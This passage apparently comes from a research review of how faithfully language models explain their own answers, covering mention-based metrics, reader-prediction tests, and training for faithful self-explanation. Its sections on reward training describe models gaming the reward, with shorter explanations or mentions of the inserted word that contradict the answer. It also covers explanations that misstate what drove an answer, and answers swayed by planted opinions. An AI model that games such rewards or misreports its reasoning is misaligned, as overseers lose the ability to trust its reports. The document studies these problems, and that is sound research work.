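Those fluctuations matter for a dataset like ComVE, where only 1.4% of the 20,000 insertions, or 280, are influential. Sampling alone makes a true positive rate near 0.5 uncertain by about 0.03 either way, and the uncertainty is larger because many of the insertions share a text. The outermost line also passes through points that happen to land too high and leaves out those that land too low, so explanations with no information will tend to score slightly above 0.5. This bias is probably only 0.01 or 0.02 here, but small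 differences between models on ComVE shouldn't be taken seriously.

A bigger limitation is that F-AUROC depends on the model following length instructions. If the invented model wrote its concise explanations no matter what length it was asked for, its score would fall from 0.79 to 0.68, even though those explanations would be no worse. If it always wrote comprehensive ones, it would score 0.75. Siegel and colleagues accept this deliberately, because the alternative of fitting a smooth curve through one or two points would give a model credit for lengths it cannot produce.

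So the score mixes two abilities, explaining what mattered and adjusting the level of detail. Readers interested only in the first can look at the individual points. Most of the area also lies to the right of the comprehensive point, where explanations include so much irrelevant material that hardly anyone would want them. Two models can therefore have similar total scores even if they differ noticeably at useful lengths.

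### What counts as a mention

All these scores depend on detecting mentions, which is harder in prose than in a list. Siegel and colleagues count a mention if the inserted word, or any word with the same stem, appears in the explanation. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it produces several kinds of error.

Word matching misses synonyms. If the inserted word is "joyous" and the explanation says the horses are happy, the software finds no mention of the word. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases, which justified word matching for their small models. But those models had learned to imitate short human explanations, and a current chat assistant is more likely to rephrase.

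Word matching also counts denials as mentions. Suppose an explanation says that the building's greyish colour is irrelevant. This counts as a false positive if the colour had no influence, even though the statement is true, and it counts in the model's favour if the colour flipped the answer, even though the statement is false. Long explanations have more room for such remarks and for accidental matches, such as "red" in "covered".

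Having another language model judge the mentions could fix some of this. Siegel and colleagues tried it, but early results suggested that it would introduce its own errors. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses a model as judge, told to accept synonyms. In a manual check of 141 examples, 92.2% of its judgments were correct.

That isn't accurate enough when influential insertions are rare. Suppose a judge misses 8% of real mentions and reports a mention in 8% of the explanations that have none. Among the invented model's 10,000 concise explanations, it would report about 750 mentions that don't exist, while only 56 explanations mention an influential word. The table shows the effect on the scores.

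| | Concise, perfect judge | Concise, 8% errors | Comprehensive, perfect judge | Comprehensive, 8% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-CCT when 1.4% matter | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| phi-CCT when half matter | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

On the first dataset, the advantage of concise explanations disappears. On the balanced one, both scores drop but the ranking stays the same. F-AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.73. The picture study doesn't report how many of its judge's errors were overlooked mentions and how many were invented ones, so the effect on its scores could be smaller or larger. Balanced insertions are safer either way.

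### The 75-model study

Siegel and colleagues applied all these measures to 75 models from 13 families, on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Thirty-four of the models were pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and 41 were instruction-tuned, as chat assistants are. The open models ranged from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The seven models available only through a company's service included Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are now several generations old.

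For each task they used 20,000 insertions. They placed random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, then had a large Qwen model rate how natural each result was. They kept only the best 5%, because the best 20%, their cutoff in 2024, still included many bizarre sentences. In ComVE, exactly one of the two sentences is supposed to violate common sense, but even a natural insertion can leave both sentences absurd, or neither.

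The experiments tested every instruction-tuned model with five length settings, which ranged from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and included one prompt that didn't mention length. Each setting was combined with two orders (answer first or explanation first) and with prompts that did or didn't contain human-written explanations.

Phi-CCT was a good substitute for CCT. Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, it explained 92% of the variance in CCT, while the original Counterfactual Test explained 9%. The exact label probabilities therefore add little to the overall score, mainly because most random insertions hardly change them. Borderline cases, such as a shift from 1% to 49%, are rare.

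Within each model family, F-AUROC rose with size, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models generally mentioned more of the influential words at any given false positive rate. This improvement can't come from writing longer or shorter explanations.

F-AUROC had the closest association with accuracy. Siegel and colleagues suggest this may be because it is less noisy than the other measures, which is plausible. But more accurate models probably also follow length instructions better, which directly raises F-AUROC, so the association would be closer even if all the measures were equally noisy.

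They also caution against reading too much into the trend. On common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably much the same as those a person would give, so a model that has only learned to write plausible explanations will often describe its own reasons correctly. The study doesn't cover tasks where a model has some incentive to hide its reasons, and larger models might do worse on those.

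Comparing pretrained with instruction-tuned models is the most instructive way to judge what training does. By phi-CCT, the instruction-tuned models were more faithful on ECQA and the pretrained ones on e-SNLI. The true and false positive rates help explain this reversal. The pretrained models imitated the human explanations in their prompts. On e-SNLI and ComVE, those explanations are shorter than an instruction-tuned model's, and the pretrained models had lower true and false positive rates. On ECQA they are longer, and both rates were higher. At a given size, the two kinds of model often fell at different points on the same curve of true against false positive rates. Instruction tuning let users ask for more or less detail, but it didn't clearly improve the models' ability to identify what had influenced their answers.

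One-word training could have the same effect. Doi and colleagues never scored prose, but suppose someone inserted words into tweets and asked their models to explain their answers in ordinary sentences, before and after training. After training on 50,000 single words, a model may well write shorter explanations than before. If few of the insertions matter, the shorter length alone can raise its phi-CCT, just as the invented model's phi-CCT rises from 0.13 to 0.18 when it switches from comprehensive to concise explanations.

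Asking both models for all five lengths and plotting the points would show whether training made the model better at telling which words mattered or only made it briefer. It has become better if it mentions more influential words than the untrained model at the same false positive rate, and only briefer if its points have just moved along the untrained model's curve. The trained model might also answer with a single word whatever length it is asked for. After attribution training, the 13B model already had trouble following instructions to redact a tweet. All five points would then fall in nearly the same place, and F-AUROC could drop even if the model's choice of word had improved.

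## Testing whether a reader can predict the model

Scores based on mentions work only when the researcher has inserted a word to look for. A more general way to score an explanation is to show it to a reader, change the input, and check whether the reader can predict the model's new answer. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. It works for explanations of any length, because a reader can make predictions from the single word "hate" or from three paragraphs.

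*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) applied the idea to free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, but it would lead a reader to predict that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, and GPT-4 answered that it is not.

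### Precision and generality

To test an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions that it should help to answer. Readers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Questions for which it implied nothing dropped out. Two scores describe the remaining set C:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction}(x') = \text{answer}(x')\big]$$

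$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two inputs in } C$$

Precision is the share of predictions that are right. Generality is higher when the explanation covers a more varied set of inputs.

Suppose a model labels the tweet "I hate waking up early" negative. One explanation is just the word "hate". Another is "The writer hates something. Getting up early is unpleasant. Tweets about early starts are complaints." The table shows how a reader might use each explanation to predict the model's labels for six invented tweets.

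| Changed tweet | Model's answer | Prediction from "hate" | Prediction from three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I hate Mondays | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| I hate my commute | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| I hate this song | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Alarm at 5 again | Negative | (none) | Negative |
| Early flight to Rome | Positive | (none) | Negative |
| Up before dawn for the sunrise | Positive | (none) | Negative |

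The one-word explanation has a precision of 3/3, or 1.00, and the longer one has 4/6, or 0.67. Generality can be calculated with one of the similarity measures Chen and colleagues used, which divides the number of content words two texts share by the number of distinct content words in the two combined. Any two of the "hate" tweets share one word out of three, so the one-word explanation has a generality of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The longer explanation covers 15 pairs of tweets, only three of which share any words, so its generality is 0.93.

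Neither score is enough to compare explanations of different lengths. Generality measures how varied the covered inputs are but not how many there are, so an explanation that covered only two unrelated tweets would score a perfect 1. Precision is easier to keep high when an explanation covers few inputs. The new questions are also written for each explanation, so short and long explanations are tested on different questions. It is fairer to test both on the same inputs and require a prediction for each one. If the reader of "hate" tossed a coin for the last three tweets, they would get 4.5 out of 6 right on average, slightly more than the reader of the three sentences.

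On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations had a precision of between 77% and 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between two people's plausibility ratings). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help readers predict its behaviour. Precision and generality were also unrelated, so the trade-off in the example is not inevitable.

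Open-ended tasks such as summarising have no single answer to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead has the reader infer a set of possible outputs and checks whether the model's actual output is among them. A vague explanation would nearly always pass this test, so an input counts only if the explanation narrows the set considerably.

### Readers with and without the explanation

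A reader could probably label "Early flight to Rome" correctly without an explanation, so high precision may reflect an easy question. The basic control is a reader who sees the original input and answer but not the explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether 28 volunteers could predict GPT-4's answers. In the first phase, each participant saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. They had to choose yes or no every time and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

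Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. People always saw the explanations second, so practice may also have helped. The explanations made people much more confident without making them much better at predicting, which is the danger in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge.

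Language models gained far more than the volunteers did from reading the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one typical case, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 57% of the questions without the explanation and 91% with it. Its accuracy over all questions rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, a gain about half as large as the one reported. The models should have to guess every time, as the volunteers did.

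### How the changed questions alter the result

Hong and Roth also compared seven kinds of changed question. Language models wrote three kinds freely, and the other four followed fixed recipes. The table shows how often the volunteers predicted correctly.

| Kind of change | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
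| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Different assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | The animal in question is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Different term | "a sports car" for "a car" | 76% | 80% |
| Different quantity | "some birds" for "all birds" | 82% | 84% |

The kind of question affected how well a reader could predict the model far more than the explanation did. When the change is small, a reader can do well by assuming that the model will repeat its answer, so the explanation can add little. When the change introduces a new condition, the explanation often doesn't cover it. Each row is based on only 100 predictions per phase, so the differences between the gains are not reliable.

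The kind of question on which explanations helped most depended on which model was the reader. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually gained most on questions that changed a term, while GPT-4.1's gains on questions that changed a quantity were among its largest. On questions that added context, explanations helped GPT-4.1 much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4.1 already predicted 63% of the answers without an explanation, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A researcher can therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

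Model readers are also doubtful substitutes for people. On the questions both answered, the models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on StrategyQA about as well as people agreed with one another, but their readers had the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied.

### Strong readers and borrowed explanations

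Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took changed inputs from real data instead of writing them. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make predictions such as whether a patient has heart disease. In most datasets, the changed input was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five models served as readers, four of which were among the 18.

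A reader who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the room for improvement. If A is the reader's accuracy,

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 28% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Even a perfect explanation may not produce a gain of 100%, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, and a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach only 78%.

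Stronger readers still gained less from explanations. The two strongest were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 percentage points, while the other three started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 or 12. The strong readers therefore made about 23% of the improvement available to them, and the weaker ones made 33% to 36%. When a strong reader gains nothing, the explanation may be uninformative, or the reader may already have known its contents. Testing several readers and publishing their accuracy without explanations helps distinguish these two cases. One can also test only inputs that the reader gets wrong without an explanation, although the gain on those inputs is weak evidence of the gain on ordinary ones.

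An explanation may also help without containing anything specific to the model. Without one, all five readers too often predicted that the answer would change when it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this error, but perhaps any sensible account of the original answer would have too. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. These substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the normalized gain. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. This is evidence that models know something about their own decisions that other models can't easily work out, but this knowledge accounts for a small part of the benefit.

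Some explanations also mislead readers, even though explanations help on average. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

### Training models to be predictable

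If a reader's success measures faithfulness, it can also serve as a training reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models this way on the reasoning they write before answering. In the main version, they add a hint to a two-option question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. Training then repeats these steps:

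1. The model answers the question with the hint, writing out its reasoning, and also answers it without the hint.
2. A second model reads the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the first model answers without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning to state the hint's influence correctly. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the reader predicts correctly.
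4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Examples count for more when the reasoning changed whether the reader was right.

The model may go on following hints, as long as its reasoning shows when it does. To measure this, Hase and Potts combine the share of influenced answers that the reader detects (TPR) with the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader wrongly attributes to the hint (FPR):

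$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

A reader who attributes every answer to the hint scores 0, as does a reader who attributes none to it. Training gpt-oss-120b raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On sentence pairs, the reader detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A reader who saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

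The method worked less well with hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A large Qwen3 model's score rose from 53% to 57% with these hints, compared with 34% to 72% with hints in favour of an option.

Hase and Potts also trained gpt-oss-120b on more general changes to the question, such as asking it about different things or replacing "most" with "least". They kept questions that the model and the reader answered differently, so that the reader couldn't predict the model just by giving its own answer. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on sentence pairs. The advantage of seeing the reasoning over seeing only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on sentence pairs and from 1.5 to 3 on one set of ethics questions. On another ethics set and on legal questions, the reader improved just as much without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent.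 There was no gain on general-knowledge questions. Training on hints didn't help with the general changes, and neither did the reverse.

### Leaked answers and longer explanations

In some earlier tests, readers had to predict the model's answer to the same input the explanation was about. This is trivial when the explanation ends "so the answer is no", which is one reason Chen and colleagues tested readers on different inputs.

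The problem can return if the model can predict the change. In the hint training, the change was always to remove the hint, so the model could write down what it would have answered without it. In one example, gpt-oss-120b first argued that eating a husband's donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to agree with the user. The admission is honest, but the reader only has to copy the first answer to predict the answer without the hint. Similarly, a long explanation of a tweet could list the model's answers to dozens of likely edits.

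As a control, experimenters can choose the changed inputs from a wide range and show them to the model only after it has written its explanation. Hase and Potts ran a version in which the hint appeared only in the changed question. The original question didn't indicate which of six hints would be added, so the model discussed one more or less at random in its reasoning, which didn't help the reader when a different hint appeared.

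A cap on length limits how many answers an explanation can list. Testing several caps would also show how much each additional sentence improves the predictions. More text isn't always better, since for the Qwen 3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, explanations averaging 135 words helped readers more than reasoning averaging 722 words. Training can also lengthen explanations, as when Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting and the average rose from 137 to 187 words. With rewriting, the average was 133 words and results on new hints were better (81% against about 67%).

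The same test could show whether training on one-word explanations improves prose explanations. Readers would predict the Tulu-2 models' answers to the same changed tweets, before and after training, using one word, a list or a short paragraph. Because training also changed the models' answers, each version would need its own comparison group of readers who see no explanation. If paragraphs with the same word limit improved readers' predictions more after training than before, and paragraphs borrowed from another model helped less, the training would have taught the model something about its own decisions that it can express in prose.

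## Training on yes/no answers or on the written explanation

Doi and colleagues never scored their models' prose, but Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did in a similar experiment with an even shorter format, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Instead of naming a word, their models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular word or phrase had changed their answer. The researchers then checked whether the models named the same influences in prose. They also trained other copies on the prose directly.

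### Right answers that don't reach the prose

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, usually an adjective or adverb. The other was someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favoured a wrong answer. The training texts came from e-SNLI and from Social-IQA, a set of common-sense questions about social situations. ComVE and StrategyQA were held out for testing.

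For each text, Cheah and colleagues recorded the model's answer with and without the insertion. They then fine-tuned the model to say "Yes" if the two answers differed and "No" if they didn't. They report that the correlation between the model's yes/no answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66.

Qwen's results were weaker. On new texts from the training datasets, its correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. On the held-out datasets, it reached only 0.12 for random words, where the untrained model had scored 0.14, and 0.13 for opinions.

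Llama's figures look less reliable. The highest, 0.667, came from the copy trained on opinions and tested on random words, while the copy trained on random words scored 0.114 on the same test. On the opinion test, the copy trained on random words likewise scored higher than the one trained on opinions, so the two rows are probably swapped. Llama's scores on the training texts and on new texts are also identical to three decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

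When Cheah and colleagues asked the models trained on yes/no answers to explain their decisions in prose, the models failed to name the influences they had learned to detect. They often gave generic answers, such as that the word did not affect the decision. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether training on a very short format improves prose explanations, and the result is negative. However, it is thinly documented, because the tables include no scores for it.

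One possible reason is that the yes/no question names the word, so the model only has to judge it, whereas in a written explanation the model has to bring up the word unprompted. Another is that training on thousands of one-word targets taught the model to stop writing early. Cheah and colleagues raise this second possibility and say they neither confirmed it nor ruled it out. Doi and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data into their training to limit this sort of damage, but Cheah and colleagues describe no such mixture. Training a copy of the model on shuffled yes/no labels would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

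### Rewarding the explanation

For prose, Cheah and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning. The reward comes from software that checks whether an explanation mentions the insertion when it should. Their illustration is a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model answers "to be helpful". With "secretly" inserted before "stayed", it answers "to take credit". Training on this example would go as follows:

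1. Compare the two answers. They differ, so "secretly" was influential.
2. In a fresh conversation, show the model the question with "secretly" in it, followed by the answer "to take credit", and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Search each explanation for "secretly" or a variant of the word.
4. Give an explanation a reward of 1 if mention and influence agree, and 0 if they don't. Here the explanations that mention "secretly" get 1. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanations that leave the word out would get 1.
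5. Compare each reward with the average of the 16, and make the better explanations more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The last step is a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average reward from each explanation's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

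If 4 of the 16 explanations mention "secretly", the average reward is 0.25. Those four get a value of about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to mention the word. If none of the 16 mentions it, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. This matters for opinions because the untrained models rarely acknowledge them, so training has to start from the few explanations that do.

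Each model trained on 6,000 examples, which took about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Why half of the insertions should matter

In the 75-model study, only 1.4% of the ComVE insertions changed an answer. A model that never mentions an insertion would be right 98.6% of the time and get an average reward of 0.986. If half of the insertions changed an answer, its average reward would be 0.5.

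In general, if a share p of the insertions is influential, the average reward is

$$p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - p)(1 - \text{FPR})$$

where TPR and FPR are again the shares of influential and non-influential insertions that the explanations mention. The table applies this to the concise and comprehensive explanations of the invented model used earlier.

| Behaviour | TPR | FPR | Reward when 1.4% matter | Reward when half matter |
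|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions an insertion | 0 | 0 | 0.986 | 0.500 |
| Concise explanations | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.942 | 0.675 |
| Comprehensive explanations | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.701 | 0.750 |
| Repeats the whole input | 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.500 |

When insertions are rarely influential, saying nothing scores better than either kind of real explanation, so training would teach the model to say nothing. Mentioning an insertion raises the expected score only if the insertion is more likely than not to have been influential. When 1.4% of insertions are influential, the odds start at 70 to 1 against, so the model would need very strong evidence before mentioning one. When half are influential, any evidence in favour is enough.

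Cheah and colleagues therefore generated insertions until they had enough of the rarer kind, then randomly discarded some of the more common kind. They also balanced the test sets, so their phi-CCT scores (the correlation between mention and influence) are hard to compare with those of the 75-model study, which left the insertions unbalanced.

Training on balanced data makes the model mention too many insertions that had no influence when it is used on ordinary text. Suppose a trained model scores 0.536 on balanced data and makes both kinds of error equally often, so that it mentions about 77% of influential insertions and 23% of the others. In a dataset where 1.4% of insertions are influential, fewer than 5% of the insertions it mentions would have had any influence.

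### Results of the reinforcement learning

The table gives phi-CCT for each model. "Familiar" means new texts from the two training datasets, and "held-out" means ComVE and StrategyQA together.

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained on random words | Trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words, familiar | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 |
| Llama, random words, held-out | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
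| Llama, opinions, familiar | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| Llama, opinions, held-out | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, random words, familiar | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, random words, held-out | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Qwen, opinions, familiar | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.607 |
| Qwen, opinions, held-out | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.691 |

Training on one kind of insertion greatly improved explanations about that kind on the datasets used in training. With opinions, the gain carried over to held-out datasets, where Qwen scored higher than on the training datasets. With random words, the trained models scored 0.070 and 0.093 on the held-out datasets, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07, so there is little sign that the gain carried over.

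Training on one kind of insertion transferred only weakly to the other. Cheah and colleagues' text and table disagree about which direction produced Llama's score of 0.178. In the text, it is the score for training on random words and testing on opinions. They suggest that Llama had learned an abstract rule, to mention whatever changed its answer, because random words offer no fixed phrase to memorise. In the table, 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on random words, while training on random words raised the opinion score only from 0.038 to 0.057. If the table is right, the scores don't support their argument about memorised phrases.

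### What the reward can miss

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways the models could have gamed the reward. The first was to write less and so avoid mentioning anything by mistake. The explanations did become shorter. The authors call this risk-averse and warn that shorter explanations may leave out context a human overseer needs. The second was to copy the question so that the inserted word would appear in the explanation. They measured what share of an explanation's words also appear in the question, and found no significant rise among the explanations that correctly mentioned an insertion.

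The published examples suggest that an explanation can contradict the model's answer and still earn the full reward, a weakness neither check would catch. In one, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting "tutorially" into one option changes Llama's answer to a different option, which says that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training on random words, Llama explains that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a tutorially fashion. This explanation earns the full reward because it contains the inserted word.

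The opinion examples are more coherent but formulaic. In one, the question is whether a cyclist riding down the road is fixing his bike, and Qwen changes its answer from "No" to "Maybe" because a colleague favours "Maybe". The trained model gives its usual reasons, then adds that the colleague's answer is correct. That counts as a mention, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model agrees with the colleague, not that the colleague's opinion changed its answer.

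A model may also be able to earn most of the reward through a shortcut, by mentioning the colleague whenever its answer matches the colleague's opinion. The opinions always favour a wrong answer, so a model that normally answers correctly will match the opinion mainly when the opinion has swayed it. The shortcut therefore requires no knowledge of what drove the decision. At least one example does not fit this rule. On a question about a man who dated his girlfriend, both models gave the family's suggested answer with or without the suggestion, and neither trained model mentioned the family. Scoring the rule on the same test sets would show how far the trained models exceed it.

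It is also unclear whether the scores describe the behaviour of the trained model or the untrained one. Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, from the untrained model. They write in one passage that the final test uses the trained model's current answers, and in another that it uses the original answers. In the published examples, the answer to be explained is always the same before and after training, which suggests that the test uses the original answers. If so, the scores show how well the trained models explain the untrained models' answers. Guo and colleagues found that explanations followed a model's new behaviour, but they used different training and tests.

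### Causes that nobody planted

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance what caused a model's strange answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built training data from such cases with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

CHIVE runs a model many times on prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations. A second model reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. An investigating agent then makes various edits to the prompt, reruns the first model and measures how often the behaviour still appears. Finally, a judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

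In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function returns 2 to 11. Misleading parameter names caused the mistake, which appeared in 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

Each investigation provides two kinds of training target:

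- A yes/no prediction. The model sees its own earlier response and a proposed edit, and says whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The true answer comes from running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues kept only clear cases, in which the rate moved by at least 50 points or by at most 15.
- An open-ended explanation. The model says why it behaved as it did and reproduces the agent's report, with each cause next to the experiments that support it. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these reports to be partly wrong.

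Qwen3-8B was trained on investigations by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, which cost roughly 90 cents each. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its training could not simply pass on a stronger model's abilities. Each model had about 37,000 to 40,000 yes/no examples and about 22,000 to 34,000 explanations. The explanation runs went through their data three times and the yes/no runs once, so any weakness in the explanations is unlikely to come from too little training.

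### Comparing the two targets

Yes/no training improved both models on every test. On new investigations, they came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts, for both ordinary conversations and scenarios written by an automated testing tool. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also improved on two kinds of planted hints that their training had not included: a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and a cue in a multiple-choice question.

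These hint tests are stricter than the ones Cheah and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues kept only responses in which the model's answer agreed with the hint, and in half of those the model would have given the same answer without it. Noticing that the answer agrees with the hint therefore doesn't help to tell whether the hint changed the answer.

The table shows how often each model attributed its answer to the hint. The first figure in each cell covers hints that had changed the answer, and the second covers hints that had not. A good explainer has a high first figure and a low second one.

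| Model and hint | Yes/no, untrained | Yes/no, trained | Explanation, untrained | Explanation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 1% / 1% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 9% / 1% | 59% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 61% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 38% / 3% | 70% / 29% |

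Before training, the smaller model answered "Yes" to nearly every question about a hint but almost never mentioned one when it explained itself. Training on yes/no answers taught it to distinguish cases where the hint had mattered from cases where it hadn't, at least for opinions. Training on written explanations just made it attribute its answers to the hint more often, whether or not the hint had mattered.

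Open-ended explanations succeeded only with the larger model. Its accuracy over both kinds of hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus 4.8's 0.64 when explaining the same answers. Most of the gain came from opinion hints, where accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Opus always cited the user's opinion as the cause, so it did no better than chance on these hints.

The gap between the two targets is smaller for the larger model than the overall result suggests. The rates in the table imply that its yes/no accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.64, almost the same gain as for explanations, with a slightly lower final score. The trained model still answered "Yes" too rarely, so its answers understate how well its probabilities separate the cases. Yes/no training is clearly better for the smaller model, but for the larger one the result depends on whether one scores the answers or the probabilities.

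On the new investigations, Karvonen and colleagues scored the explanations by whether they helped another model predict the effects of edits. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any of the five models that read them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers and hurt the strongest, which already predicted well from the transcript alone. The explanations included confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and many were wrong. Mayne and colleagues got a more favourable result, but mostly with simple tables of features, where there are far fewer possible causes.

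Training on explanations looked better on a third measure. Karvonen and colleagues selected investigations with a single clear cause and checked whether the explanation named it. Every model trained on explanations improved. They treat this result as preliminary because the same system wrote both the training reports and the answers for the test. Length was also a problem, because untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses.

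The quality of the targets may explain why the explanations were harder to learn, since the yes/no labels come straight from experiments while the reports are another model's interpretation. A yes/no example also corrects the model on the one word that carries the answer, whereas most of the correction from a long report concerns wording. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, because the researchers found no consistent difference when they trained models on a short paragraph instead of the full report.

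The two kinds of training were separate runs, so they show which target is easier to learn from, but not whether a model trained on yes/no predictions writes better explanations afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues had the models to test this but don't report doing so. The main evidence is therefore the poorly documented failure in the experiments of Cheah and colleagues.

A single training run can also mix formats. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning on questions with yes/no, multiple-choice, numerical and free-text answers. One free-text task was to write an edit that would flip the model's own answer, which software can check by running the model on the edited input. The training improved average performance in three model families, with some transfer to tasks outside the training. Even large models have room to improve on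 yes/no questions. In one arithmetic problem, a misleading sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 attempts, but the model predicted that the sentence would make no difference.

### Does a model know more about itself than others can learn?

A model that learns to predict its own behaviour may be using internal information, or it may only have learned from the training data how such a model tends to behave. Researchers call the first possibility privileged access. *Looking Inward* (2024) introduced the usual test, which trains one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it may have information that the data didn't contain.

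Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 23,944 yes/no examples for each run. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The yes/no training had taught the models something true about their own behaviour, but another model could learn it equally well.

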